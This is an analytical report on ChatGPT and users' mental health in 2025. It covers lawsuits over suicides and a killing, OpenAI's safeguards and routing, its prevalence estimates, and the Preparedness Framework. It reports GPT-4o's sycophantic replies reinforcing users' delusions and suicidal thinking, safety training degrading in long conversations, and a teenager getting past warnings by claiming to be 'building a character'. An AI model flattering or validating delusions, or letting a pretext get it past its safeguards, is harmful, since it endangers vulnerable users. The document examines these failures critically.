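OpenAI filed its answer in court on 25 November. It denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and argued that, so far as anything could be called a cause, his "misuse" of the product had contributed. The company pointed to its terms of use, which required users under 18 to have a parent's consent, prohibited using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and prohibited bypassing its safeguards. NBC News' report on the filing, reposted as 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, lists several further defences:

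- ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times.
- Other people had failed to respond to obvious signs of distress.
- Users accept that they rely on ChatGPT at their own risk.
- GPT-4o had passed thorough mental-health testing before its release.
- Section 230, a federal law that largely protects online platforms from liability for content on them, barred the claims.

The ban on using ChatGPT for suicide in OpenAI's terms of use doesn't make such use unexpected, and OpenAI had trained the model to respond to it. The Raines' lawyers claim that the product must be reasonably safe in any foreseeable use. The rule against bypassing safeguards helps OpenAI more, because Adam's parents say he got past warnings by giving harmless reasons, such as "building a character". Even then, a court might ask why such a simple excuse worked for so long.

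OpenAI has a stronger argument about causation. Adam had told ChatGPT that he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he started using it, according to the filing quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). This makes it harder to know whether he would have lived without ChatGPT. But the family claims that the design was "a substantial factor" in his death, which could be true even if he was already at risk, and people at risk are the ones safeguards most need to protect.

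Both sides can cite the 100 referrals, which show that ChatGPT often gave the recommended response but also suggest that it repeatedly detected danger and then continued the conversation.

Edelson called OpenAI's answer "disturbing", said the company had ignored the final hours of Adam's life, and accused it of twice changing the Model Spec to require ChatGPT to engage in discussions of self-harm. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI complained that the family had quoted "selective portions" of the chats. OpenAI filed the transcripts under seal, so outsiders could not check either account against the whole conversation. On 17 December, OpenAI added that the family wanted to keep only part of the transcripts sealed, and that the company would follow the court's decision.

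### The seven suits of November

On 6 November 2025, three survivors and the families of four people who had died sued OpenAI and Altman in California. They alleged that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o's release and limited its safety testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces seven more suits over safety, mental health* (2025). The plaintiffs' lawyers summarised the cases in a request for a single judge to handle them, which accompanies San Francisco Superior Court's later ruling, *Order Re* (2026).

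| Person | Age | Harm alleged in the request | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zane Shamblin | 23 | Delusional disorder, suicidal thoughts | Died |
| Joseph Ceccanti | 48 | Delusional disorder, suicidal thoughts | Died |
| Amaurie Lacey | 17 | Delusional disorder, suicidal thoughts | Died |
| Joshua Enneking | 26 | Delusional disorder, suicidal thoughts | Died |
| Hannah Madden | 32 | Delusional disorder, suicidal thoughts | Survived |
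| Allan Brooks | 48 | Delusional disorder | Survived |
| Jacob Irwin | 30 | Delusional disorder, suicidal thoughts | Survived |

The lawyers gave Enneking's age as 32 in one place and 26 in another. The table uses 26 because 32 is also Madden's age and may have been copied by mistake.

The lawyers used the phrase "AI-related delusional disorder" for every plaintiff, including Adam Raine, whose parents' original complaint is mostly about suicidal thoughts and dependence. The phrase is the lawyers' label and doesn't establish seven diagnoses. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, called the request "a partisan presentation".

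In all four November lawsuits over deaths, the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of violating California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. Shamblin's parents also allege manslaughter. OpenAI had not directly responded to these lawsuits when it responded to the Raines' lawsuit.

In the suicide cases, the plaintiffs have to connect ChatGPT's replies to a death that may have had many causes. The replies could have contributed by providing information, encouraging secrecy or making suicide seem reasonable, and each of these would need different evidence. The number of deaths among users is weak evidence by itself. At 10 suicides per 100,000 people a year, close to the worldwide rate, 800 million users would have about 80,000 suicides a year even if ChatGPT had no effect. The content of the conversations is much more informative than the fact that someone who died had used ChatGPT.

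For delusions, the conversation can provide more direct evidence. Brooks's transcript shows a belief that did not exist on 6 May growing with each exchange, and shows who introduced each new element. This makes it fairly plausible that the replies helped create the belief. The transcript doesn't establish why Brooks was susceptible when most people who ask ChatGPT about pi are not. Cannabis, lack of sleep or an undiagnosed illness could have contributed.

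### The killing of Suzanne Adams

A lawsuit over violence has to establish a longer chain of causes. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, in San Francisco on 11 December.

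The estate alleges that ChatGPT validated Soelberg's paranoid beliefs over months of conversation, including that his mother was spying on him, and made her a target. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said it would review the filing.

The claim can succeed only if ChatGPT's replies strengthened Soelberg's delusions about Adams and those delusions contributed to the killing. Soelberg already had serious mental-health problems, so the estate must show that ChatGPT made them more dangerous, but not that it started them. Most people with delusions never attack anyone, so it is hard to predict that a delusion will lead to violence, or to prove that it did. But OpenAI's defences in Raine about misuse and the terms of use fit this case badly, because Adams was not the user, had broken no rule, and had no conversation in which ChatGPT could have referred her to help.

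### The New York Times investigation

In November, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reported nearly 50 cases of people having mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries did not explain how they found the cases. People had been writing to The New York Times for months about truths that ChatGPT had supposedly revealed to them, and its reporters had found Brooks through a comment he posted on Reddit. If they found most of the others in similar ways, severe and unusual cases would be over-represented. We can't calculate rates from such a collection, or conclude that 18% of people in a ChatGPT-related crisis end up in hospital. But nearly 50 cases are enough to show that Torres and Brooks were not isolated cases.

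For the investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. They learned that Altman and other leaders had received a wave of puzzling emails in March 2025, before the sycophantic update. The senders said that ChatGPT understood them as no one else had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the emails and asked colleagues to look into them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said this put the new behaviour "on our radar".

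OpenAI still had little idea how widespread the problem was. Its investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress. The company had plenty of data on how often users came back, and by April daily and weekly return rates had become important measures of success.

OpenAI said its testers had not specifically flagged sycophancy in the April update, but three employees said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in that version. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal test result. Even so, people at OpenAI seem to have identified the fault more clearly than its public explanation suggested. Four employees also said that users in the A/B test were more likely to return daily to the new version.

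After withdrawing the update, OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which, judging by Altman's posts, was also too sycophantic. Going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The return to the March version probably mattered more than the short-lived update, because that version was the default when Torres and Brooks had their conversations in May.

Some staff had seen related dangers much earlier. In 2020, OpenAI's technology powered Replika, an app for creating AI companions, and some users said they needed theirs to manage depression or suicidal thoughts. Gretchen Krueger, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, asked the underlying model about suicidal thoughts and eating disorders, and some of its answers gave disturbing guidance. Krueger told the reporters that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Other employees argued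 at the time that adults should be free to use such products.

In 2025, Altman said publicly that serious problems could arise for "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". Mental-health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this might understate the risk, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking. Both estimates could be right, because far fewer people have a crisis than are prone to one.

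OpenAI had introduced a less validating model by August, but the pressure to grow continued. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Higher use does not necessarily lead to more harm, but OpenAI had already released one harmful update partly because people returned to it more often.

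### Complaints, a hearing and letters from officials

WIRED magazine found from public records that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, had received about 200 complaints mentioning ChatGPT by August 2025. Most concerned ordinary matters such as cancelling a subscription, but at least seven alleged delusions, paranoia or similar crises. Anyone can file a complaint, and the FTC doesn't have to verify it, so the complaints alone don't establish harm.

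On 11 September the FTC ordered OpenAI and six other companies, including Meta and Character.AI's maker, to supply information about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they tested for and limited harm to children and teenagers, and how they made money from users' engagement. The FTC can study an industry this way without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The inquiry's focus on young people matched the Raine case but not those of Torres, Brooks and Soelberg, who were all middle-aged.

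Matthew Raine testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 September, alongside Megan Garcia, whose son had died after using Character.AI. Senators heard the families' allegations but did not try to establish what had caused either death.

State attorneys general, who enforce consumer law, also wrote to the companies. In August, 44 of them sent a letter that focused on sexual conversations between chatbots and children. On 5 September, the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI about the deaths in California and Connecticut and said its safeguards had not worked. Their letter carried particular weight because both offices were then reviewing OpenAI's plan to change its corporate structure.

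In December dozens of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and 12 other companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs", and this time their concerns included harm to adults. They asked for safety tests before release, independent audits and a way to notify users who had seen harmful replies, and wanted the companies to commit to these changes by 16 January 2026. Altman advertised for a Head of Preparedness about three weeks before that deadline.

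## August to December 2025: OpenAI's safeguards and its count of users in distress

When the attorneys general wrote in December, OpenAI had been changing ChatGPT for four months and had published an estimate of how many users showed signs of psychosis, mania, suicidal planning or emotional reliance. The estimate is the best evidence from 2025 on the scale of the problem Altman named in his post, but it is easy to misread.

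### Break reminders and the return of GPT-4o

On 4 August, OpenAI began interrupting long sessions with a pop-up asking whether it was a good time for a break. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) shows the pop-up with two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". The reminder may help someone who has lost track of time, but someone who believes they have made a historic discovery, as Allan Brooks did, has an obvious reason to continue.

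In the same post, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had in rare cases missed "signs of delusion or emotional dependency". It also confirmed that it tracked how often people returned. But a person with severe emotional reliance also returns every day, so the return rate can't show whether people find the product useful or have a harmful attachment to it.

Three days later OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed the older models from ChatGPT without notice. Many users protested, some because they had lost a tool they worked with and others because they had lost what they regarded as a friend or partner. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is editing its GPT-5 rollout on the fly*, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within 24 hours. Altman wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o" (Willison, 2025). By 12 August GPT-4o was back in the model menu by default for all paid users, and Altman promised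 "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

OpenAI said later that month that GPT-5 gave poor responses in mental-health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o. So the company had returned the model that handled these emergencies worse to the people who most wanted it, some because they were attached to it. But VentureBeat noted that a sudden change of model can also destabilise someone who treats it as a companion.

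Altman discussed this attachment in a post on X a few days after the launch. He called it "different and stronger" than people's attachment to earlier technology and wrote that suddenly removing the old models had been a mistake. He also wrote that if a user was "in a mentally fragile state and prone to delusion", OpenAI did not want the AI to reinforce that. He said most users could tell reality from fiction or role-play, but "a small percentage cannot". Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, reproduced this passage along with Altman's note that it was his current thinking and "not yet an official OpenAI position".

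Altman added that using ChatGPT as a therapist or life coach could be "really good". He could also imagine many people trusting it with their most important decisions, which he said "could be great" but made him "uneasy".

This was more specific than what he wrote in December, because he named a mechanism, the reinforcement of delusions. But he described the danger as one to users who were already fragile. Brooks and Eugene Torres may not fit that description, since neither had a known history of psychosis.

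The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned in 2023 that chatbots could trigger delusions in vulnerable people. He later said he had seen many more reports of this since April 2025, according to The Decoder's *Psychiatrist warns of AI-driven delusions as OpenAI's Sam Altman admits risks*. Monthly views of his original article had risen from about 100 to over 1,300, and users and their families were emailing him. These are better signs of public interest than of illness, and Østergaard called for studies to test the hypothesis.

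### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

On 26 August, the day the Raine family sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which describes several safeguards. Since early 2023, the company had trained its models to withhold instructions for self-harm, respond with sympathy and direct people to crisis lines. Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, checked the models' replies and blocked those that broke the rules. Staff reviewed conversations in which a user seemed to be planning to hurt someone else, and could refer an imminent threat to the police. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing users' privacy.

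OpenAI then acknowledged that these safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that, as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly recommend a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer it should have withheld.

Long conversations give a model more chances to produce an unsafe reply, and the risk is higher still if its safeguards degrade along the way. If each reply has a 99% chance of being safe, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of 100 replies is unsafe. If the chance of a safe reply drops to 97% after the first 50, the chance of at least one unsafe reply rises to about 87%.

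OpenAI also acknowledged that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and let through content they should have blocked. It said its first safeguards had concentrated on acute self-harm, leaving ChatGPT less prepared for mania. In OpenAI's example, a user who has not slept for two nights and feels invincible says they can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might take this as play, ask curious questions and subtly reinforce the belief. OpenAI was working on an update that would have ChatGPT explain the danger of sleep deprivation and recommend rest instead.

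The headline of Psychiatric Times' *OpenAI Finally Admits ChatGPT Causes Psychiatric Harm* (2025) overstates what OpenAI had admitted. The company had acknowledged that ChatGPT missed warning signs and that its safeguards could fail, but not that the chatbot had caused anyone's illness. Psychiatric Times welcomed the promised improvements but doubted that OpenAI would keep to them, because it believed the company had a history of putting profit before safety.

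### Routing, parental controls and the expert council

On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced a 120-day plan, which ran to the end of the year. ChatGPT already had a router, software that chooses which model answers a message. Under the plan, the router would send some sensitive messages, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before replying. OpenAI said that in its tests, reasoning models followed safety rules more consistently. The router would do this whichever model the user had picked, so someone who had chosen GPT-4o might get an answer from GPT-5.

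OpenAI was testing the system by late September. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the router worked message by message, that each switch was temporary, and that users could find out which model was active by asking ChatGPT. Subscribers could not turn the router off, and TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one complaining of "silent overrides, secret safety routers".

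In early October OpenAI began sending sensitive parts of conversations to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model it had just updated to recognise distress, The Hans India reported in *OpenAI Routes Sensitive Chats to GPT-5 Instant for More Supportive Responses*.

Routing switches the user to a different model, but that model presumably still receives the earlier conversation. When reporters gave Gemini and Claude excerpts from Brooks's chats, both responded much as ChatGPT had. Switching models may therefore help little in an advanced delusional spiral unless the developer has trained the new model for that situation, as OpenAI was trying to do with the October update.

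Parental controls followed on 29 September. A parent invites a teenager to link accounts, or the other way round, and the other person has to accept. The teenager's account then automatically shows less graphic content and less sexual or violent role-play. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) lists what parents can change:

- set quiet hours when ChatGPT is unavailable
- switch off voice mode, image generation or memory
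- keep their child's conversations out of model training

The controls also include an alert for parents. If OpenAI's system detects that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, a small trained team reviews the situation. If the team sees signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and phone notification, unless they have opted out. OpenAI expected some false alarms but preferred them to failing to alert a parent. It was still working out when to contact emergency services if it could not reach a parent.

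The alert is a bigger change than the break reminder because it brings in another person. In the Raine case, the family alleges that OpenAI's system flagged hundreds of messages and nobody stepped in. But the alert protects only teenagers with linked accounts, and a teenager can refuse the invitation or unlink later, although the parent then receives a notice. A teenager who hides their distress from their parents may well do either.

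On 14 October, OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced a group of researchers who would advise the company on healthy use of AI. They included specialists in child development, digital mental health and human-computer interaction. Some members had already helped word the parental alerts. The council could only advise, and OpenAI said it remained responsible for its own decisions. ICT&health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT* (2025), citing the technology site Ars Technica, reported that none of the eight members specialised in suicide prevention.

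### Altman's claim that OpenAI had mitigated the problem

On the same day, a week after the council's first meeting, Altman announced on X that OpenAI would loosen ChatGPT's restrictions and, in December, allow erotica for verified adults. According to Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025), he wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many users who had no such problems. He said that because OpenAI had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and had new tools, it could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases".

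Altman also promised a version of ChatGPT that "behaves more like what people liked about 4o". Users could have it act like a friend, but "only if you want it, not because we are usage-maxxing", meaning trying to maximise use of the product. Letting users choose is a reasonable protection for most adults, but a poor one against emotional reliance, because the people most attached to a friendly chatbot are the most likely to choose it.

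In *Sam Altman says OpenAI fixed ChatGPT's serious mental health issues*, Keegan responded, "Well that was quick." Altman had made the claim 42 days into a 120-day plan. Other critics, including the entrepreneur Mark Cuban, worried mostly that children would get past the age checks. *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'* (Nolan, 2025) reports Altman's reply that erotica was only one example of more freedom for adults, that the mental health protections would stay, and that OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world". Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Nolan that OpenAI had probably seen strong user demand for emotional engagement.

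The most detailed criticism came from Steven Adler, who had led product safety at OpenAI in 2021. In an opinion piece for The New York Times, reprinted by DT Next as *Moral hazard*, he wrote that Altman had provided little evidence that the risks were gone. Adler wanted regular public reports on mental-health risks, perhaps every quarter, like those that social media companies publish on other kinds of safety. He also wrote that OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy before the April update with less than $10 of computing power.

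Altman's claim was defensible in that "mitigate" means reduce, and OpenAI soon published estimates of a large reduction. But he used the claim to justify loosening restrictions, and whether that was safe depended on how much harm remained, which he did not say.

### The report of 27 October

Thirteen days later, OpenAI published its estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. The company had updated GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, on 3 October, and the post described the results for psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance.

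OpenAI first wrote guides, which it called taxonomies, describing the signs of each problem and the replies that ChatGPT should and should not give. It used them to train the model, to look for the signs in real conversations and to judge the replies. If a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, for instance, OpenAI wants ChatGPT to take the fear seriously, say plainly that no aircraft can do this, and suggest contacting a professional or someone the user trusts.

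OpenAI's Global Physician Network included nearly 300 doctors and psychologists, who between them had practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them helped with this work. Some wrote ideal replies or advised on the approach, and others rated different models' replies. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 replies.

To evaluate the update, OpenAI estimated how often ChatGPT gave undesired replies in real use, had language models grade its replies in difficult test conversations, and asked clinicians to rate replies.

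| Measure | Psychosis, mania and related signs | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users showing signs in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages containing signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired replies in real use, compared with August's GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Replies that passed the automated test, August to October | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |
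| Fall in undesired replies as rated by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |

Of the two suicide figures in the upper rows, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

### How much the update improved ChatGPT

The automated scores rose sharply, but OpenAI had chosen test cases that its existing models handled badly, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). This can make a new model look better than it is. Suppose an old and a new model each fail 10% of conversations, independently of each other. If testers keep only the conversations that the old model failed, the old model scores 0% on them and the new one scores about 90%, although neither is better overall. This selection probably explains some of the rise from 27% to 92%, but nobody outside OpenAI can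 say how much.

OpenAI also used the same taxonomies to train the model and to grade it. This is sensible if the taxonomies are right, but it means a high score mostly shows that the model learned OpenAI's rules.

The clinicians' ratings are a useful check on the automated results, and they suggest a smaller improvement. Failures on the automated mental-health test fell by about 90%. The clinicians found 39% fewer undesired replies, even though they were comparing the new model with GPT-4o, which OpenAI considered worse than August's GPT-5. The percentages need not match, because the two sets of conversations differed. I would give more weight to the clinicians' figure, although some of the clinicians came from the network that helped define a good reply.

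The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of replies, which OpenAI called fair. How much better this is than chance depends on the share of replies they rated as desirable, which OpenAI did not publish. Two people rating at random would agree 50% of the time if each rated half the replies as desirable, and 68% of the time if each rated 80% as desirable (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The clinicians' agreement is clearly better than the first figure but only a little better than the second. Because experts disagreed about roughly a quarter of the replies, a model that scores 97% on a test has met one of several standards that clinicians might defend.

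OpenAI also reported more than 95% reliability in a new set of difficult long conversations, where it had admitted weakness in August. The update caused little visible decline elsewhere. For example, accuracy on short factual questions fell from 46% to 44%.

The estimate for real use is the most relevant to users, but OpenAI gave only the reduction in undesired replies, 65%, and not the rate that remained. That rate would be 3.5% if 10% of replies in these conversations had been undesired before the reduction, or 0.35% if 1% had been.

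### What the counts can and cannot tell us

Of 800 million weekly users, the 0.07% showing possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week comes to 560,000 people. The 0.15% showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent comes to 1.2 million, as does the 0.15% showing possible signs of heightened attachment. Some people appear in more than one group, so the total could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if the groups overlap completely, to nearly 3 million, if they barely overlap.

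These are large numbers, but people have psychosis and suicidal thoughts whether or not they use ChatGPT. To know whether these problems are more common among ChatGPT's users, we'd need to compare them with other people over the same length of time, but most official statistics cover a year and OpenAI's figures cover a week.

For suicidal planning, the US government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health found that about 1.4% of American adults had made a suicide plan in the previous year in 2023. That looks nine times as high as OpenAI's 0.15%. But a person who made a plan in March does not necessarily have one in October. The weekly rate depends on how many weeks of the year a typical person in this group spends planning:

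Weekly rate = yearly rate × weeks affected ÷ 52

If the answer is one week, the weekly rate is about 0.03%, and OpenAI's figure is five or six times as high. If it is 12 weeks, the weekly rate is about 0.32%, and OpenAI's figure is less than half of that. The two figures match if the answer is between five and six weeks. The survey doesn't show which number of weeks is right, so the comparison can't show whether suicidal planning is unusually common among ChatGPT's users.

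OpenAI's estimate for psychosis is also hard to interpret. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 has schizophrenia. At that rate, 800 million users would include almost 2.7 million people with the illness, nearly five times the 560,000 in OpenAI's estimate. Many people with schizophrenia have no obvious symptoms in a given week, especially if they are being treated, and many of those who do would not reveal them to a chatbot, so the gap doesn't mean that ChatGPT users are unusually healthy. OpenAI's figure also includes mania, which occurs in other illnesses.

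ChatGPT's users also differ from the general population in age and country, and probably in their reasons for wanting someone to talk to. A fair comparison would need similar people who don't use ChatGPT, assessed in the same way.

Even a rate above the ordinary one would not show that ChatGPT was the cause, because people in distress may turn to it for help. Au Yeung and colleagues point out that we cannot tell whether the 0.07% represents psychosis in general or delusions associated with AI, and that no one outside OpenAI has validated its figures. ChatGPT could also be harmful even if the rate were ordinary, because it could worsen the condition of many people who were already ill without adding anyone to the count.

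Adler complained that OpenAI had left out earlier figures that would show whether things had improved. Such figures would help, especially if OpenAI used the same method for all of them. OpenAI warned that future measurements might not be comparable with those it had published, because it kept changing its tools.

### Why rare signs are hard to count

OpenAI's automated detector had to find something that affects fewer than one user in a thousand. At that prevalence, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. For example, a detector might have 90% sensitivity, so it catches 90% of people who show signs, and 99% specificity, so it correctly clears 99% of those who don't. At a prevalence of 0.07%, 700 in a million users show signs.

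- The detector catches 630 of the 700 and misses 70.
- It also flags 1% of the other 999,300, which is 9,993 people.
- It flags 10,623 people in all, of whom only 630, or about 6%, show signs.

Counting the alerts would give a prevalence of 1.06%, about 15 times the true figure. Analysts can correct for this if they know the detector's error rates, but small mistakes in those rates can greatly distort the estimate. If they believed that the detector wrongly flags 1.05% of people without signs, when it really flags 1%, their corrected estimate would be about 0.014%, a fifth of the true figure.

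OpenAI described the same trade-off in a footnote, saying it had to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations. It did not publish its detector's error rates or a range around its estimates, so the figure of 560,000 looks more precise than it is. OpenAI later said the estimates "come with uncertainty" and could change significantly, according to the Pulitzer Center.

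The same arithmetic applies to safeguards that depend on detection. With the illustrative detector, a router would move about 16 users without signs to another model for every user with them. That might explain some of the subscribers' irritation in September. Briefly changing a user's model does little harm, so OpenAI could accept many false alarms when routing, but it would need to be much more certain before sending an ambulance. This is one reason to have people review an alert before anyone contacts a parent.

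### GPT-5.1 and the December rules for teenagers

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.1 Instant, came after the promise to make ChatGPT friendlier without making it less safe. It was more conversational than its predecessor, but it did slightly worse than the 3 October model on the difficult tests for mental health and emotional reliance. It still did better than the August version. OpenAI published the test results on 12 November in its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025).

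OpenAI explained that these tests approached a worst case because they typically used very long conversations that already contained bad replies from older models. In A/B tests with real users, the company saw slightly better results on mental health and worse results on emotional reliance, both with low statistical confidence. It said it would keep investigating after launch. The declines were small, and measuring them before release was progress since April, when OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. But OpenAI released a model that had scored slightly worse in the company's own tests on two of the problems Altman had called mitigated a month earlier.

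By then, OpenAI had added mental health and emotional reliance to its standard pre-release checks. It kept these checks separate from the Preparedness Framework, under which it assessed GPT-5.1 for biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and self-improvement risks.

On 18 December, OpenAI published *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), which added rules for users aged 13 to 17. Under these rules, ChatGPT should put a teenager's safety first even when this conflicts with other goals, encourage offline relationships, avoid talking down to teenagers or treating them as adults, and be clear about what they can expect. It should take extra care with subjects like self-harm, romantic role-play and eating disorders, and with requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. If there is imminent danger, it should urge the teenager to contact emergency services.

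These rules describe how OpenAI wants ChatGPT to behave, but they don't prove that it behaves that way. They also depend on knowing who is a teenager. OpenAI was beginning to introduce a model that predicts a user's age, and planned to apply the teenage settings whenever it was unsure. The rules would have covered only one of the seven people whose cases reached court in November, Amaurie Lacey, who was 17.

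## How the post was read, and who got the job

Altman's post came nine days after OpenAI published its rules for teenagers. Many reporters took the post as a description of the job. Rogelberg wrote that the new head would reduce harms "like user mental health and cybersecurity". Ha's *OpenAI is looking for a new Head of Preparedness* (2025) described an executive who would study risks "ranging from computer security to mental health". O'Brien's Verge article, *Sam Altman is hiring someone to worry about the dangers of AI*, put mental health first among the new head's responsibilities.

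OpenAI also published a formal job listing, and in it the company did not ask anyone to work on users' mental health.

### The job listing

OpenAI's job listing, *Head of Preparedness*, offered $555,000 a year plus equity to someone who would "lead the technical strategy and execution" of the company's Preparedness Framework. The new head would run a small team that would test what models can do, write threat models (accounts of how an ability could lead to disaster) and coordinate safeguards. The results were to "directly inform launch decisions".

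In the listing, OpenAI gave two examples of major risk areas, "cyber, bio", and said experience in threat modelling, cybersecurity, biosecurity or deception by models would be nice to have. It did not mention psychiatry, psychology or suicide prevention. The words "mental health" appear once, among the staff benefits.

The listing left some room for mental health. It mentioned cyber and bio only as examples, and one of the duties was to "refine and evolve" the framework as new risks or outside expectations emerged. A new head who thought mental health belonged in the framework could have proposed adding it. But someone who read only the listing would not have guessed that the chief executive had just put mental health first among the challenges.

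The simplest explanation is that another executive was already responsible for this work. *OpenAI's Fidji Simo says Meta's team didn't anticipate risks of AI products* (Paoli, 2025) reports that Simo, OpenAI's CEO of Applications, was heading the company's mental-health initiative in November 2025, and that addressing these concerns had been Simo's first task under Altman. This arrangement is practical because break reminders and parental controls are product changes. One drawback is that the executive in charge of the safeguards presumably also had to answer for the product's growth.

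### What the Preparedness Framework covers

The listing makes more sense alongside the policy that the new head would carry out. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of that policy, dated 15 April, the company limits the framework to new risks of severe harm. By severe harm it means that thousands of people die or suffer "grave injury", or that the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tests and guards against such harm in three tracked categories:

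- biological and chemical capabilities
- cybersecurity
- AI self-improvement

Each category has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if its abilities would significantly increase the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and "Critical" if they would open a new route. In cybersecurity, for example, a model that can automatically find and exploit important software flaws reaches High.

Before releasing a model that the framework covers, OpenAI runs automated tests and sends the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. If the model has reached High, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. The group reviews those safeguards and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. A board committee oversees the decisions.

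Tracked categories come with thresholds and reports, so making something a tracked category gives OpenAI a formal reason to delay a launch. OpenAI had pre-release tests for mental health by November 2025, but they were outside this system.

In a footnote to the definition of severe harm, OpenAI wrote that its wider safety work covered "many" risks "with harms below this severity", and that it had set a high bar so that the worst risks would get enough attention. Leaving mental health out of the framework therefore does not show that OpenAI was ignoring it. The wider work included the routing of sensitive messages and the alerts to parents.

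The framework also fits mental-health harms poorly, whatever their size. OpenAI designed its tests to find the most that a determined attacker could get out of a model, so it runs them on versions that almost never refuse. Mental-health harms depend on how ChatGPT behaves by default towards someone who isn't attacking anything. A new version can be much worse for a person in a delusional spiral without being more capable than the old one. The framework covers incremental updates if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", which the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 probably did not.

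OpenAI could have written a category about behaviour if it had wanted one. The framework also has research categories for risks that OpenAI studies but does not yet track. Two of these, deliberate underperformance on tests and undermining safeguards, already cover what a model tends to do (its "propensity") as well as its ability.

### The removal of persuasion

The persuasion category was the closest the earlier framework came to covering the effect of conversation on a user. OpenAI removed that category in the April 2025 version, nine days before it began releasing the sycophantic update. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a summary by OpenAI, says the company would deal with persuasion through the Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

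In the framework, OpenAI explained why it would no longer cover persuasion. It argued that many persuasion problems needed solutions across society and that the category did not meet its criteria. In the same passage, OpenAI said it would continue to study models' "persuasive and relational capabilities", including their effect on emotional well-being, which is close to users' mental health.

Most critics of the removal were thinking about politics and disinformation, but Courtney Radsch, a technology policy researcher, told Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, that persuasion could be "existentially dangerous to individuals such as children". Oren Etzioni, who founded a group that fights AI-manipulated media, called the change a mistake. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding "key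 risk areas". However, an AI safety researcher who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously found it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through the terms of service, partly because such persuasion is hard to test for before release.

Keeping the category would probably not have stopped the April update, because OpenAI's persuasion tests had measured shifts in political opinion. But it would have given staff an obvious place to add a test of whether a model strengthens a user's false beliefs.

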